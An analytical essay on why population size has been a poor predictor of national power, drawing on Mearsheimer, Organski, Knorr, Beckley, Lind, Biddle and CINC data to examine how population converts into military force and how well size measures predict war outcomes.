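# Why population size has been a poor predictor of national power

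## What national power is and how a population becomes part of it

National power is a state's ability to get its way against other states, with war as a last resort. Governments and scholars have long counted population among its main sources, since people grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army. Yet populous states have often lost to states with far fewer people.

| War | Population, loser to winner | Winner |
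|---|---|---|
| Qing China and Britain, 1839–1842 | about 15 to 1 | Britain |
| Spain and the Dutch Republic, 1568–1648 | about 5 to 1 | Dutch Republic |
| Russia and Japan, 1904–1905 | about 3 to 1 | Japan |
| Jin and Song China and the Mongols, 1211–1279 | about 100 to 1 | Mongols |

The ratios are rough, and the Mongol one is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. They cover only home populations, so Spain's figure excludes its possessions elsewhere and Britain's excludes India. Counting India on the British side would still leave the question of how a small population had conquered it. Four upsets cannot show how common upsets are, which takes statistical tests across many wars, but they do suggest that victory depends on a good deal besides population size. Some arguments about AI also infer power from numbers, in this case the number of copies of a model that could run at once.

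### Two meanings of power

Scholars use "power" in two senses. The first is the resources a state has, such as people, wealth and arms. The second is outcomes, meaning who prevails in a war or dispute. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known definition of the second sense when he wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

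John Mearsheimer, a realist theorist of international politics, defines power as resources rather than outcomes in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. He argues that if power meant winning, nobody could assess the balance of power until the war was over. North Vietnam would also count as more powerful than the United States because it won their war, a conclusion few people would accept. Finally, if power and political results were the same thing, nobody could study how power, a means, affects those results, which are ends. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, takes the same view of Vietnam and treats power as a probability of prevailing, so one defeat does not prove that a state was the weaker side.

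Kitchen warns just as firmly against the opposite mistake of treating resources as power itself. Soldiers and money have potential, and how much of it a state realizes depends on the opponent and the setting. He compares them to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker.

Mearsheimer traces the gap between resources and outcome most closely in Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia. The French spearhead outnumbered the Russian front-line armies by 449,000 to 211,000, and the French troops were better. Six months later Napoleon had 93,000 soldiers left. Mearsheimer attributes this to "non-material factors", among them the weather, disease and the Russian strategy of retreating and scorching the earth. That label is too broad. Sickness, desertion and empty countryside on a long march are failures to bring an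 army to the fight in working order, and a careful quartermaster could have estimated some of them from the distances and the fodder, but nobody has a good way to measure luck and resolve before a war.

A forecast needs both senses of power. It has to start from resources, because an analyst can count them in advance, but it tries to predict outcomes, which also depend on luck and resolve. A forecast based on population can therefore be wrong in two separate ways, because a large population may yield little military force and a large force may still lose.

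Even measuring a country's resources is less straightforward than it sounds. Kitchen notes that when Nigeria's statisticians revised the basis of their GDP figures in 2014, reported GDP rose by 89 percent overnight, and many of the standard formulas for national power would have rated the country almost twice as powerful as before.

### The steps from people to power

Latent power is the population and wealth from which a state could build military force. Mearsheimer names both as its main components but measures it by wealth alone. He does so because he argues that a state needs a large population to become very wealthy, but that a large population does not guarantee great wealth. During the Cold War, China and India had far more people than either superpower, but neither was as powerful.

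He also claims that states with small populations cannot be great powers, citing present-day Israel and Sweden. This fits the period he studies, which begins in 1792, better than the century and a half before. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) use a standard list of great powers that includes the Dutch Republic from 1609 to 1713 and Sweden from 1617 to 1721. Both states could afford to hire foreign soldiers, so they fielded armies as large as those of much more populous rivals.

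Between latent power and a won war lie seven steps, and a state can stumble at any of them.

Before people can add to national power, they must produce more than they eat. A state's gross resources are its total output, troops or people, with no costs deducted. Its net resources are what remains after the costs of production, subsistence and internal security. Suppose that 100 million people in one country each produce 1.2 times what it takes to keep one person alive, while 10 million in another each produce 4 times that amount. The larger country's gross output is 120 million units and the smaller one's is 40 million. After subsistence, the larger has 20 million left and the smaller 30 million, before either pays for internal security. *Wealth and Power* compares Britain and Russia, which had similar gross national products for most of the century after 1815. Russian peasants consumed much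 of their own output, however, and Mearsheimer attributes Russia's defeats in the Crimea and against Japan in good part to how little latent power it had. *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (Anders, Markowitz and Fariss 2020) introduces a measure called surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus the income that covers the population's basic needs. In its models of why states arm, using surplus domestic product gave strong support to the theory that states respond to the distribution of power, while using GDP gave mixed support. These results concern decisions to arm and don't show whether surplus domestic product predicts who wins wars.

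A government then has to collect the surplus. Its extraction capacity is its ability to obtain money, goods and service from its population. If that capacity is low, even a rich society may contribute little to a war.

The mobilized share, which some writers call the military participation ratio, is the fraction of a population under arms. Onorato and colleagues compute it as army size divided by total population. They leave out reserves, colonial troops, civil defence units and domestic police, and they try to count the men actually serving because states have an incentive to inflate the figures on paper. They could not consistently separate foreign soldiers from native ones, so a high share does not always mean that many of a country's own people served.

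Recruits also need equipment and skill. Mearsheimer argues that a state without advanced industry cannot make the weapons an army needs to survive in combat, and that the relevant industry changes over time, from steel in the mid-nineteenth century to jet aircraft in the mid-twentieth.

An army must reach the battlefield and stay fed there. Before railways, large armies could not bring enough supplies with them, so they lived off the land they crossed. Onorato and colleagues point out that Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place.

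Once the force arrives, commanders have to use it well. In the spring of 1940, the German army beat British and French armies of roughly its own size and strength, and Mearsheimer credits the German strategy. If neither side wins quickly, the state has to replace its losses, possibly for years. Mearsheimer thinks the balance of resources is generally an unreliable predictor of victory, but he grants that it matters most in long wars of attrition.

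### A simple product

Four numbers are enough for a first account of how a population turns into force at the front:

F = P × m × d × q

P is the population, m the share of it that is mobilized, d the share of mobilized troops that the state delivers to the theatre of war, and q the effectiveness of each soldier there relative to a standard soldier. F is the force in the theatre, measured in standard soldiers. Surplus and extraction affect F through m, because someone has to feed and pay the troops, and through q, because someone has to arm them. How the force is used in battle is also part of q. F leaves out replacement because it describes a single moment, while a long war depends on how both sides' forces change from month to month.

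An invented pair of states shows how the factors combine.

| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Population (P) | 100 million | 10 million |
| Mobilized share (m) | 0.5% | 3% |
| Share delivered (d) | 10% | 50% |
| Effectiveness per soldier (q) | 1 | 2 |
| Force in the theatre (F) | 50,000 | 300,000 |

The large state has ten times the people but a sixth of the force. The small state mobilizes six times the share of its population, delivers five times the share of those it mobilizes, and gets twice as much from each soldier. Each of these advantages is smaller than the tenfold population gap, but together they multiply to 60. The large state would need 600 million people to match the small state's force through population alone. It could also match that force at its existing size by mobilizing 3 percent of its population, as its opponent does.

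The product is a bookkeeping device rather than a law, because its factors depend on one another. Suppose the large state raises its mobilized share to 3 percent, but the single road to the theatre can carry food for only 50,000 men. The state now has 3 million soldiers instead of 500,000, but still only 50,000 at the front, so d falls from 10 percent to under 2 percent. Meanwhile, 2.5 million workers have left the fields and workshops, which reduces the surplus available to arm the soldiers and probably lowers q as well. Improving one factor can also raise another, since a state that builds a railway for its army may then find a larger army worth raising.

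Anyone who estimates q after a war, by asking how good the winner's soldiers must have been, can make the product fit any war. That reasoning is circular, which is also Mearsheimer's objection to defining power by outcomes. The product explains a result only when the estimate of q comes from other evidence, such as weapons, training or performance in earlier fighting.

### How population can matter greatly and still predict badly

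Force is the product of population and other factors, so doubling the population doubles the force if everything else stays the same. Population can still be a poor predictor of force, which a little statistics can explain exactly.

Take two opponents and divide one side's force by the other's. The result is the ratio of their populations times the ratio of everything else (m × d × q). In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, this becomes f = p + r, where f is the log of the force ratio, p the log of the population ratio and r the log of the ratio of the rest. Now consider many such pairs. If p and r are unrelated, the share of the variation in f that p accounts for is

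var(p) / (var(p) + var(r)).

When r and p vary equally, population accounts for half the variation in force. When r has twice the standard deviation of p, and so four times its variance, population accounts for one fifth. The effect of an extra million people is the same in both cases, and only the spread of the other factors differs.

Population predicts force even less well if populous states tend to do badly on the other factors. If r still has twice the standard deviation of p, and the correlation between them is −0.5, the covariance of p with f is var(p) − 0.5 × 2 × var(p), which is zero. Population alone would then be no linear guide to the force ratio, even though every additional person still added to force in full proportion.

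These numbers are invented, but a negative relation of some size is plausible. Poor farming countries can have very large populations and little surplus, and large territories can lengthen supply lines. A small state with no offsetting advantage also has good reason to avoid war with a much larger one, so the small states that do fight such wars are probably better organized, richer or closer to the battlefield than small states in general.

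Measurements exist for the mobilized share, at least. Onorato and colleagues give figures for thirteen great powers in the years when they were at war. The lowest share is 0.2 percent in every century from the seventeenth to the twentieth. The highest is 5.6 percent in the seventeenth century, 8.2 in the eighteenth, 5.4 in the nineteenth and 16.1 in the twentieth, leaving out Sweden's 19 percent in 1632, which is inflated by foreign troops. The share therefore varied about twenty-seven-fold in the nineteenth century and eighty-fold in the twentieth, more than any population ratio in the table of wars except the Mongol one. This comparison somewhat overstates the factor's importance, because a great power in a minor war may mobilize few people simply because it needs few. The share that states could have mobilized must have varied less than the share they actually mobilized.

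The same data also suggest that armies grew because they drew on larger populations. Between the seventeenth and the nineteenth century, the average wartime army in the sample grew fivefold, from about 95,000 men to about 480,000, while the average share of the population mobilized barely changed, from 1.8 percent to 1.7. The populations were larger partly because countries grew and partly because the list of great powers changed.

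## Why theorists have counted population as a basis of power

Theorists have counted population as a basis of power because it changes slowly. A government can buy rifles within a year, build a railway within ten, and set up a working tax office or a general staff within a generation. It can copy all of these from a rival, but not the rival's population. If other advantages spread from state to state, the most populous states should eventually become the strongest, even if they start out weak. Many twentieth-century writers on population and power made some version of this argument, though they knew that populous countries could be weak.

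Hans Morgenthau made a more limited claim in his textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948). The P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory* notes that he counted population among the elements of national power, alongside natural resources and industrial capacity. A modern war needs factory workers, soldiers and even more people to keep those soldiers supplied, and a country with few people cannot fill all these jobs at once. He thought a country had to be among the more populous to become or remain a first-rate power, but that a large population did not make it powerful by itself.

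The sociologist Kingsley Davis wrote an essay called "The Demographic Foundations of National Power" in 1954. In a chapter of Hauser's *Population and World Politics* (1958), he argued that population affects power indirectly. The number and type of people in a country influence its economic and social organization, which in turn influences its power.

Mearsheimer also counts population as a basis of power. He measures latent power by wealth alone, but he thinks only populous states can become very wealthy. For 1816 to 1960, he estimates wealth from iron and steel output and energy consumption. Peasants who eat most of their own harvest add little to either figure, so even hundreds of millions of them barely raise a country's estimated latent power until it industrializes.

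### How populous states are supposed to overtake

In *Plenty of People* (1948), the demographer Warren Thompson expected economic and political power to shift towards the growing populations of the East, provided that the gap in economic efficiency between East and West kept narrowing. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski turned this idea into power transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958), and he and Katherine Organski took up its demographic side in *Population and World Power* (1961). The theory is mainly about war, which it predicts is most likely when a challenger draws level with the leading state. Its adherents explain the challenger's rise by its resources of power, which a University of Hawaii summary lists as population, productivity and political capacity (a state's coherence and stability).

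Population limits how much a state can produce. One person can produce only so much with the best methods known at the time, so a state's greatest possible output is that amount times its population. Farming societies all produce far less than this maximum, because most people in them produce little more than they consume. Organski called the power of populous countries at this stage potential power.

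Then one country industrializes, and it need not be a large one. Britain, the United States and the German states together made less than a tenth of the world's manufactures in 1800 and more than half in 1900, according to the political scientist Michael Beckley's *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (2025). By then people in the leading industrial countries earned eight to ten times as much as people in China or India. But industry spreads, and late developers can grow faster than the pioneers did because they can borrow methods the pioneers had to invent. How fast they grow depends partly on whether their governments can collect taxes, keep order and move people and savings out of farming. Growth slows once a country has fully industrialized. If every country reached that point, their ranking by power would be close to their ranking by population.

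The condition for overtaking is simple. If P is population and y output per head, a late developer B has a larger economy than the leader A when

y_B / y_A > P_A / P_B.

A country with four times the leader's population needs only a quarter of the leader's output per head to match its total output. Suppose the country's output per head starts at a twentieth of the leader's, so that its economy is a fifth the size, and the ratio of output per head then rises by 4 percent a year. Its economy would match the leader's after about 41 years. A country with the same starting ratio and rate of improvement but only as many people as the leader would take about 76 years, because it would have to match the leader's output per head.

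Organski's theory thus predicts that populous states will be weak before they develop and strong afterward. Even if the theory were entirely right, population would have matched power poorly in 1840, when one small country had industrialized and the most populous ones had not. Britain's victory over Qing China fits the theory well, but the Dutch and Mongol victories fit it badly because both came before any country had industrialized, when output per head differed much less between countries.

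### Knorr's correction

Organski proposed gross national product as the measure of power. The reasoning, as Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, is that power comes from what a population can produce, and that leaders who feel threatened can move money into arms because it can be spent on anything.

The economist Klaus Knorr had already seen a difficulty with this. In *The War Potential of Nations* (1956) he argued that a war effort has to come out of a "disposable surplus", the part of output that remains after the needs of civilians and the upkeep of the economy. This is an early form of what Beckley and others now call net resources. Leaving upkeep aside, and writing s for what one person needs to live, the surplus is

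P × (y − s).

If output per head stays the same, each additional person adds y − s to the surplus, which is close to nothing in a poor farming country. If the land already has all the workers it can use, an additional person adds nothing to output but still has to eat, so the surplus falls by s. Population growth can therefore weaken a state, and measures of gross output would not show it. Knorr also counted administrative competence and the will to fight as parts of war potential, alongside economic capacity.

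Surplus domestic product, which Anders and colleagues introduced, deducts $3 a day per person from GDP to cover subsistence. Fisunoglu and colleagues doubt that it improves on GDP, pointing out that North Vietnam mobilized its people effectively despite being far poorer than South Vietnam. Their objection is fair for soldiers but weaker for equipment, because North Vietnam received much of its heavy weaponry from the Soviet Union and China and did not have to pay for it out of its own surplus. The two measures give nearly the same ranking of the great powers since 1980, though India rises more slowly when subsistence is deducted.

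### China and India as tests

In 1958 Organski expected China to become the most powerful country in the world, and left open only how long it would take. China was then very poor, and a forecast based on its output at the time would have gone badly wrong. Measured at purchasing power parity, which values goods at common international prices, China's GDP passed that of the United States around 2015, by the reckoning of Fisunoglu and colleagues. When they weight GDP by an index of political capacity, the two countries come close to parity around 2019. (CINC, which includes head counts, has China ahead as early as 1995, a result they dismiss.)

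At market exchange rates, China has not overtaken the United States. Beckley reports that its GDP fell from 70 percent of American GDP in 2020 to 64 percent in 2024. Which measure matters depends on what a government wants to buy. Purchasing power parity is the better guide to soldiers' pay and concrete, which China buys at home in its own currency, and exchange rates are the better guide to imported oil and machinery. Organski was clearly right that China's power would grow enormously. Whether he was right that China would take first place is still disputed, and his prediction cannot yet be proved wrong because he gave no date.

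Scholars disagree about India, which is now the most populous country and whose workforce should keep growing into the 2040s. Fisunoglu and colleagues expect it to join China and the United States as one of this century's great powers, but Beckley thinks it lacks the foundations to do so. Nearly a quarter of its working-age adults in 2020 had never attended school, and four in five of those who had attended lacked basic skills in mathematics and science. More than 80 percent of its workers have informal jobs that the state cannot tax, and its busiest port handles a seventh of the volume of China's busiest port.

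China and India have about the same number of people today, so population cannot explain why China's economy is so much larger. A defender of Organski can reply that India has not finished developing, but could give the same reply if India were still poor in 2080. Organski's theory predicts what will follow if a populous country industrializes under a capable government, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the country will do so.

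### Whether China's size tells now

Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy in the Biden administration, have revived the argument that size brings power. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *America alone can’t match China. With allies, it just might* (2025), they write that once countries are about equally productive, those with more people and territory eventually pull ahead. In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Doshi cites the precedent of Britain, whose share of world manufacturing halved between 1870 and 1910 as the United States and Germany grew. He notes that China has four times the American population, twice the manufacturing capacity and an economy 25 to 30 percent larger at purchasing power parity.

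These figures imply that output per head in China is about a third of the American level, so the rule about equally productive states does not yet apply to the two countries. China leads in total output because its population is large enough to make up for the threefold gap in productivity. This is Organski's mechanism operating well before its last stage.

In Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*, Doshi recalls that China used its dominance in rare earths in 2025 to make the United States retreat from parts of its trade and export-control policy. This success is better evidence for the value of controlling a bottleneck than for the value of a large population, because a country of ten million people that refined 90 percent of the world's rare earths might have managed something similar.

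Jennifer Lind's *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about China using a more systematic method. She drew up a list of the great powers since 1820 with help from historians and political scientists, then looked for the measures that best reproduced it. GDP did well, and so did GDP multiplied by GDP per head. GDP per head alone did poorly, because many minor countries are rich. The table gives her figures as percentages of the leading state's level.

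| | GDP | GDP × GDP per head | Military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median great power | 27% | 15% | not given |
| Soviet Union | 44% | 16% | 100% |
| China today | 130% | 36% | 32% |

The second measure equals P × y², so it counts population once and productivity twice. A country with four times the leader's population therefore needs half the leader's output per head to draw level, rather than a quarter. China is far below that level but is still far stronger than the Soviet Union was. It also spends only about 2 percent of its GDP on its military, against as much as 14 percent for the Soviets, so it has room to spend more. Lind concludes that China is a superpower and that India and Russia are not even great powers, a conclusion she defends at greater length in *Back to Bipolarity*.

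Her method is limited because it identifies countries that resemble those scholars have called great powers, and scholars may have judged partly by size and wealth. She also argues that Russia would have defeated Ukraine if it were a great power. This means inferring power from outcomes, which is the circular reasoning Mearsheimer objected to.

### Ageing and the end of overtaking

Beckley accepts that population growth helped to make rising powers and concludes that no more will emerge without it. Industrialization allowed wealth and population to grow together, whereas earlier gains in output had gone to feeding more people. This pattern is now reversing in most large economies. By his figures, China will lose about 240 million working-age adults over the next 25 years and gain more than 178 million retirees, while the United States will gain about 8 million working-age adults and 24 million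 retirees.

| | China now | China in 25 years | United States now | United States in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age adults (millions) | 980 | 740 | 216 | 224 |
| Retirees (millions) | 211 | 389 | 64 | 88 |
| Working-age adults per retiree | 4.6 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

China would still have more than three times as many working-age adults as the United States, but ageing does much more damage to its net resources than to its advantage in numbers. Each working-age adult in China now supports fewer retirees than an American does, but in 25 years each would support more, and China's output per head would be much lower than America's. China's tax revenue has already fallen from 18.5 percent of GDP in 2014 to under 14 percent in 2022.

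Ageing also affects a country's ability to recover from war. Beckley told Tufts Now (2026) that Germany could return to power twenty years after the First World War, and the Soviet Union after the Second, because their economies and populations were growing fast. A country with a shrinking population may never recover from such losses.

Doshi replies that demographic decline may not have much effect for another ten to fifteen years, and that a country can become more formidable while its economy slows. Lind adds that fast-growing economies normally slow at middle income, as Japan's, South Korea's and Taiwan's did, and that earlier predictions of Chinese collapse failed. These replies don't refute Beckley's view of 2050, but they do show that his argument is of little use in judging the risk of a crisis in the next decade, and he does not claim otherwise. In the Tufts Now interview, he calls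 China a massive threat because he thinks slowing powers tend to become more aggressive, though he doubts how well it could turn its scale into power. He says the United States also has trouble turning its latent power into forces on the ground.

These writers disagree about China, but none of them expects a very small country to take its place. The Alexander Hamilton Society observes that few states have become great powers without a population that was large by regional or world standards. In Lind's data, three quarters of historical great powers had at least 17 percent of the leading state's GDP. A country exactly as productive as the United States, which has roughly 340 million people, would need about 58 million to reach that level, and a country twice as productive would need 29 million. The threshold is not strict, since the other quarter fell below it and some states have hired foreign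 soldiers or drawn on colonies. Still, a country of five million would have to be nearly twelve times as productive as the United States to reach it on its own. A very large population does not guarantee reaching it either, since India, with more people than any other country, is still below it.

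## How well population and other indicators predict who wins wars

Researchers test an indicator of power by counting how often the side with the higher score won in past wars. An indicator unrelated to victory would be right about half the time. Population has mostly been tested as one part of a larger measure, and the one scholars of war use most often is the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC).

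### How CINC counts people

CINC comes from the Correlates of War project, which has collected data on states and their conflicts since the 1960s. The current edition, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. A state's score for each year is the average of its shares of the world total in six categories: population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. A state with a tenth of the world total in every category would score 0.1.

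Two of the index's six indicators, total population and urban population, measure population because the project set out to measure demographic, industrial and military strength with two indicators each. The codebook, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), explains that an indicator had to mean roughly the same thing in 1816 as it does now, and in states at very different stages of development. Few statistics meet this standard, but head counts come closer than most. Urban population is a number of people rather than a percentage, so a mostly rural country with several huge cities can score higher on this indicator than a small country where everyone lives in town. Military personnel is also a head count, so half of the index's indicators count people.

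A typing error once showed how much a head count can affect a country's capability score. An early edition of the data listed Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. When Correlates of War corrected the figure, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The error had more than doubled the score by adding about 14 million soldiers, without any increase in spending, steel or fuel.

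The averaging causes a further difficulty, which two invented states make plain.

| Share of world total | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | 2% |
| Urban population | 10% | 3% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 3% |
| Military spending | 2% | 12% |
| Iron and steel | 1% | 13% |
| Energy | 2% | 12% |
| CINC | 0.075 | 0.075 |

An index that averages its indicators can rate two states as equal even when one has ten times the other's population and almost no industry, because a large population can make up for a lack of steel. If power is instead calculated as the product of population, mobilized share, delivery and effectiveness, one factor close to zero brings the whole result close to zero.

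According to its codebook, the project designed CINC to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, and left how far these explain success as a question for research. It never claimed that CINC was the best available predictor of who wins. The project left out location because its value depends on the opponent, and political institutions and the competence of military leaders because they affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities. These omitted factors are much the same ones that determine how many troops a state can mobilize, deliver and use well. A victory by the side with the lower CINC score is therefore not in itself evidence that population or steel production matters little.

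### Giving income more weight than people

In a 2018 article, *The Power of Nations*, Beckley proposed a different indicator, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, as a rough guide to net resources. GDP represents the size of a country's resources, and GDP per head represents how efficiently it uses them. Lind applied this measure to China as P × y², in which income per head (y) counts twice.

Squaring income per head makes a large difference when a small rich state faces a populous poor one. If one state has 13 times the people of another, the smaller state matches it on Beckley's measure with an income per head √13, or about 3.6, times as high. To match it on GDP, the smaller state would need an income per head 13 times as high. On surplus domestic product, the measure from Anders and colleagues, the required ratio varies with how close the larger state is to subsistence.

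| Measure | Formula | Income per head the smaller state needs, as a multiple of the larger state's |
|---|---|---|
| Population | P | no income is enough |
| GDP | P × y | 13 |
| Surplus domestic product, larger state at 1.2 times subsistence | P × (y − s) | 3 |
| Surplus domestic product, larger state at 10 times subsistence | P × (y − s) | 11.8 |
| Beckley's proxy | P × y² | 3.6 |

Here s is the income one person needs to live. When a rich country is compared with one of near-subsistence farmers, surplus domestic product and Beckley's proxy adjust for wealth by nearly the same amount. When both countries are rich, surplus domestic product behaves almost like GDP, while Beckley's proxy still rewards income just as strongly. Deducting subsistence cannot justify that extra reward, so it has to rest on the claim that richer countries also fight more efficiently. The reasoning also does not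 require an exponent of exactly 2. An exponent of 1.5 or 2.5 would express the same idea, and it would take data from a large number of wars to determine which fits best.

### What the counts of victories show

Beckley tested the measures on wars and lesser disputes between two states from 1816 to 2010. The table gives the percentage of these conflicts that the side with the higher score won.

| Measure | 54 wars | 276 disputes |
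|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 78% | 70% |

For wars, these percentages correspond to about 37 correct forecasts for GDP, 38 for CINC and 42 for Beckley's proxy. The proxy's lead over GDP could be luck even in the most favourable case, where the two measures disagreed in only five wars and the proxy was right in all five. Five coin flips all land the same way one time in sixteen. If the measures disagreed more often, with GDP right in some of those cases, luck would explain the gap more easily. The proxy's lead of some 16 cases in the disputes is better evidence, but how much better depends on how often the measures disagreed.

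Gross size predicted winners reasonably well in this sample. Random guessing would get 37 or more of 54 wars right only about one time in 200. Although CINC includes head counts, it did no worse than GDP.

These success rates are less impressive when compared with how often attackers win. thirdwave's *The Power of Nations Code*, a personal web page whose results need checking, reruns the public data by pairing the state that started each war with its target. Beckley's proxy predicted the winner in 107 of 141 pairs, or 76 percent. But the attacker won in 99 of the 141 pairs, so always predicting an attacker win would have been right 70 percent of the time. The proxy still adds information, because attackers won 83 percent of the time when it favoured them and only 40 percent when it favoured the target.

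thirdwave also computed how much of the variation in victory and defeat each measure accounts for, using the attacker's share of the two sides' combined score. The result was 7 percent for CINC, 12 percent for GDP and 26 percent for the proxy. A forecaster who used the best of the three would still have about three quarters of the variation left to explain.

### Coin flips

Other scholars are more critical of gross size. Biddle (2006) writes in *Military Power* that the standard measures of capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes, and he includes demographic, economic and industrial strength among the poor indicators of military power. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reports the same finding for defence budgets, troop numbers and equipment stocks as predictors of victory in battle.

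Biddle's explanation is force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. He argues that an army that cannot protect itself from modern firepower is destroyed before its numbers can make a difference. Beckley answers that such studies find no effect of size because they use gross indicators, which do not subtract the costs of size, and that size would predict better with those costs subtracted.

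That answer can be only part of the explanation, judging by Beckley's own figures. The gross indicators in his sample were right about 70 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. The choice between gross and net can account for the step from about 70 percent to 78, but not for the difference between 50 and 70. Part of that difference probably comes from what the two scholars set out to explain. Beckley counts who won wars and disputes, including many from the nineteenth century. Biddle studies how much ground an army takes or holds, how quickly, and with how many casualties, in conventional land warfare since 1900. An army can win its war and still do badly on all three measures, as a large army often does when it wears down a better one.

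Predicting losses is much harder than predicting winners. Biddle notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts forecast American casualties with methods ranging from computer models to historical analogies, and even the closest estimate was more than twice the true number. Some official projections were too high by a factor of over 200.

Small samples make all these conclusions unstable. Ludvík, in *The Poverty of Statistics*, examined nine conflicts between great powers over about 160 years. The side that had spent more on its military before the war won six of them, and the side with the larger army won four. Coin flips would pick the winner in six or more of nine wars a quarter of the time, and in four or fewer half of the time, so nine wars are too few to show which indicator predicts better.

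### The Arab–Israeli wars

A single rivalry can also affect how well population appears to predict victory. Biddle counts 46 wars between states in the twentieth century in the Correlates of War data, and Israel fought one or more of its Arab neighbours in six of them. Israel defeated more populous opponents in four of those wars, in 1948, 1967, 1973 and 1982. Britain and France fought on Israel's side in 1956, and the fighting of 1969–1970 had no clear winner.

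If the more populous side won 25 of the other 42 wars, or 60 percent, adding the four Israeli victories would lower the rate to 25 of 46, or 54 percent, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. But many of the same strengths and weaknesses were at work in all four Israeli wars, so they are not independent evidence and deserve less weight than four upsets in different parts of the world.

The Arab-Israeli wars also matter for Beckley's comparison. Egypt had roughly twelve times Israel's population in 1967, but Israel ranked higher on his proxy because its income per head was more than about three and a half times Egypt's. Population therefore gives the wrong forecast, unlike the proxy. GDP probably does too, since Israelis were not twelve times as rich as Egyptians. A few such cases would be enough to give the proxy a lead of four or five wars, although a list restricted to wars between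 two states leaves out some of the fighting in which several Arab states took part.

### Letting the data choose the weights

CINC gives each of its six parts the same weight, and Beckley's proxy fixes the weights by assumption. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) instead used machine learning to find weights that fit the data. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, explains that they entered the parts of CINC separately into a set of statistical models and trained the models on the outcomes of past disputes. The resulting score is the estimated probability that one state would defeat another if they fought.

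Carroll and Kenkel found that the ordinary ratio of CINC scores was barely better than guessing at predicting how disputes ended, while their own score, built from the same underlying data, did far better. This suggests that the raw numbers on people, troops and steel hold more information than the usual average captures. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict Beckley's 64 percent, because most militarized disputes end without a winner, and a measure may be fairly good at picking winners but useless at predicting stalemates.

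An analyst can use a score trained on outcomes to predict which state is likely to win, but the score does little to explain why. It also comes close to defining power by results, which was Mearsheimer's objection. It avoids outright circularity only if it also predicts the outcomes of disputes that were not used to train it.

The choice of measure may matter less in practice than these scholarly disputes imply. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that CINC, surplus domestic product, Carroll and Kenkel's scores and similar measures all correlate strongly with one another. They all rate the United States as strong and Luxembourg as weak, and differ mainly on populous poor countries and small rich ones, which are the countries that the argument against using population relies on.

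### The wars that never happened

Every test described so far uses conflicts that took place, and governments do not choose their wars at random. Small states with no offsetting advantage have good reason to avoid fighting much larger ones, so the recorded wars probably leave out many of the easiest victories for large states. Biddle raises this problem about tests of military capability in general, including his own, and admits that its severity is hard to judge.

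A hypothetical set of 200 disputes shows how large the distortion could be. In half of them, one side has a far larger population, and in the other half, the two sides have nearly equal populations.

| | Quarrels | Quarrels that become wars | Wars the larger side wins | Wins for the larger side if all had fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided pairs | 100 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Nearly equal pairs | 100 | 40 | 22 | 55 |
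| Total | 200 | 50 | 27 (54%) | 150 (75%) |

The smaller side yields in 90 of the lopsided quarrels because it would lose. A historian who studied only the 50 wars would conclude that population hardly predicted who won, even though the larger side would have won three quarters of the quarrels if all of them had ended in war.

Evidence from 1816 to 2014 supports part of this account. *The Balance of Power and War* uses CINC scores to study military confrontations and finds that pairs of states with very unequal scores fought less often, and that the stronger state in a pair was more likely to start the fight. In its model, a state with a tenfold advantage has about 21 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation in a given year than a state facing an equal. The chapter treats the two findings as contradictory because one supports the theory that parity keeps the peace and the other supports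 power transition theory. But both can be true, since the first concerns how often a pair fights and the second concerns which state starts the fight. Both would occur if weak states avoided fights and strong states started most of the few lopsided ones.

The chapter also finds that the balance of power has little practical effect on the probability of a confrontation, partly because most pairs of countries have no confrontation in most years, so any change in the probability is tiny. Even a tiny change can alter the mix of wars available to historians.

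Selection can also make size look more useful than it is, if strong states attack only when the season, the allies and the enemy's politics also favour them. The high success rate of attackers in thirdwave's rerun is consistent with this. Beckley's disputes allow a rough check. They should include some of the cases missing from the list of wars, because a state can enter a dispute with only a threat and back down without fighting. Gross size predicted the outcomes of disputes slightly less well than those of wars. The check is weak because large states may care little about many minor disputes, but it gives no sign of a large hidden advantage for size. States that give way before anyone makes a military threat appear in neither list.

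### How poor a predictor

Gross size, measured by GDP or CINC, correctly identifies which of two states won a war about 70 percent of the time. That is a useful record, so "poor predictor" is too strong here. The phrase fits better when size is used to predict how decisively a state wins or how well its army fights, or when a forecaster expects doubling the advantage in size to bring a correspondingly better chance of victory.

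Population alone is probably a worse predictor than either. It omits income per person, which deserves extra weight if Beckley is right, and it ranks poor, populous countries above small, rich ones that might defeat them. Biddle's conclusion about demographic strength also supports this view. However, all of this evidence comes from countries that were willing to fight. Someone who knows only that one state has ten times the people of another should probably expect the smaller one to give way in a serious dispute, but should be much less sure of the outcome if the smaller one decides to fight.

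## What is left after a population is fed and policed: Qing China against Britain

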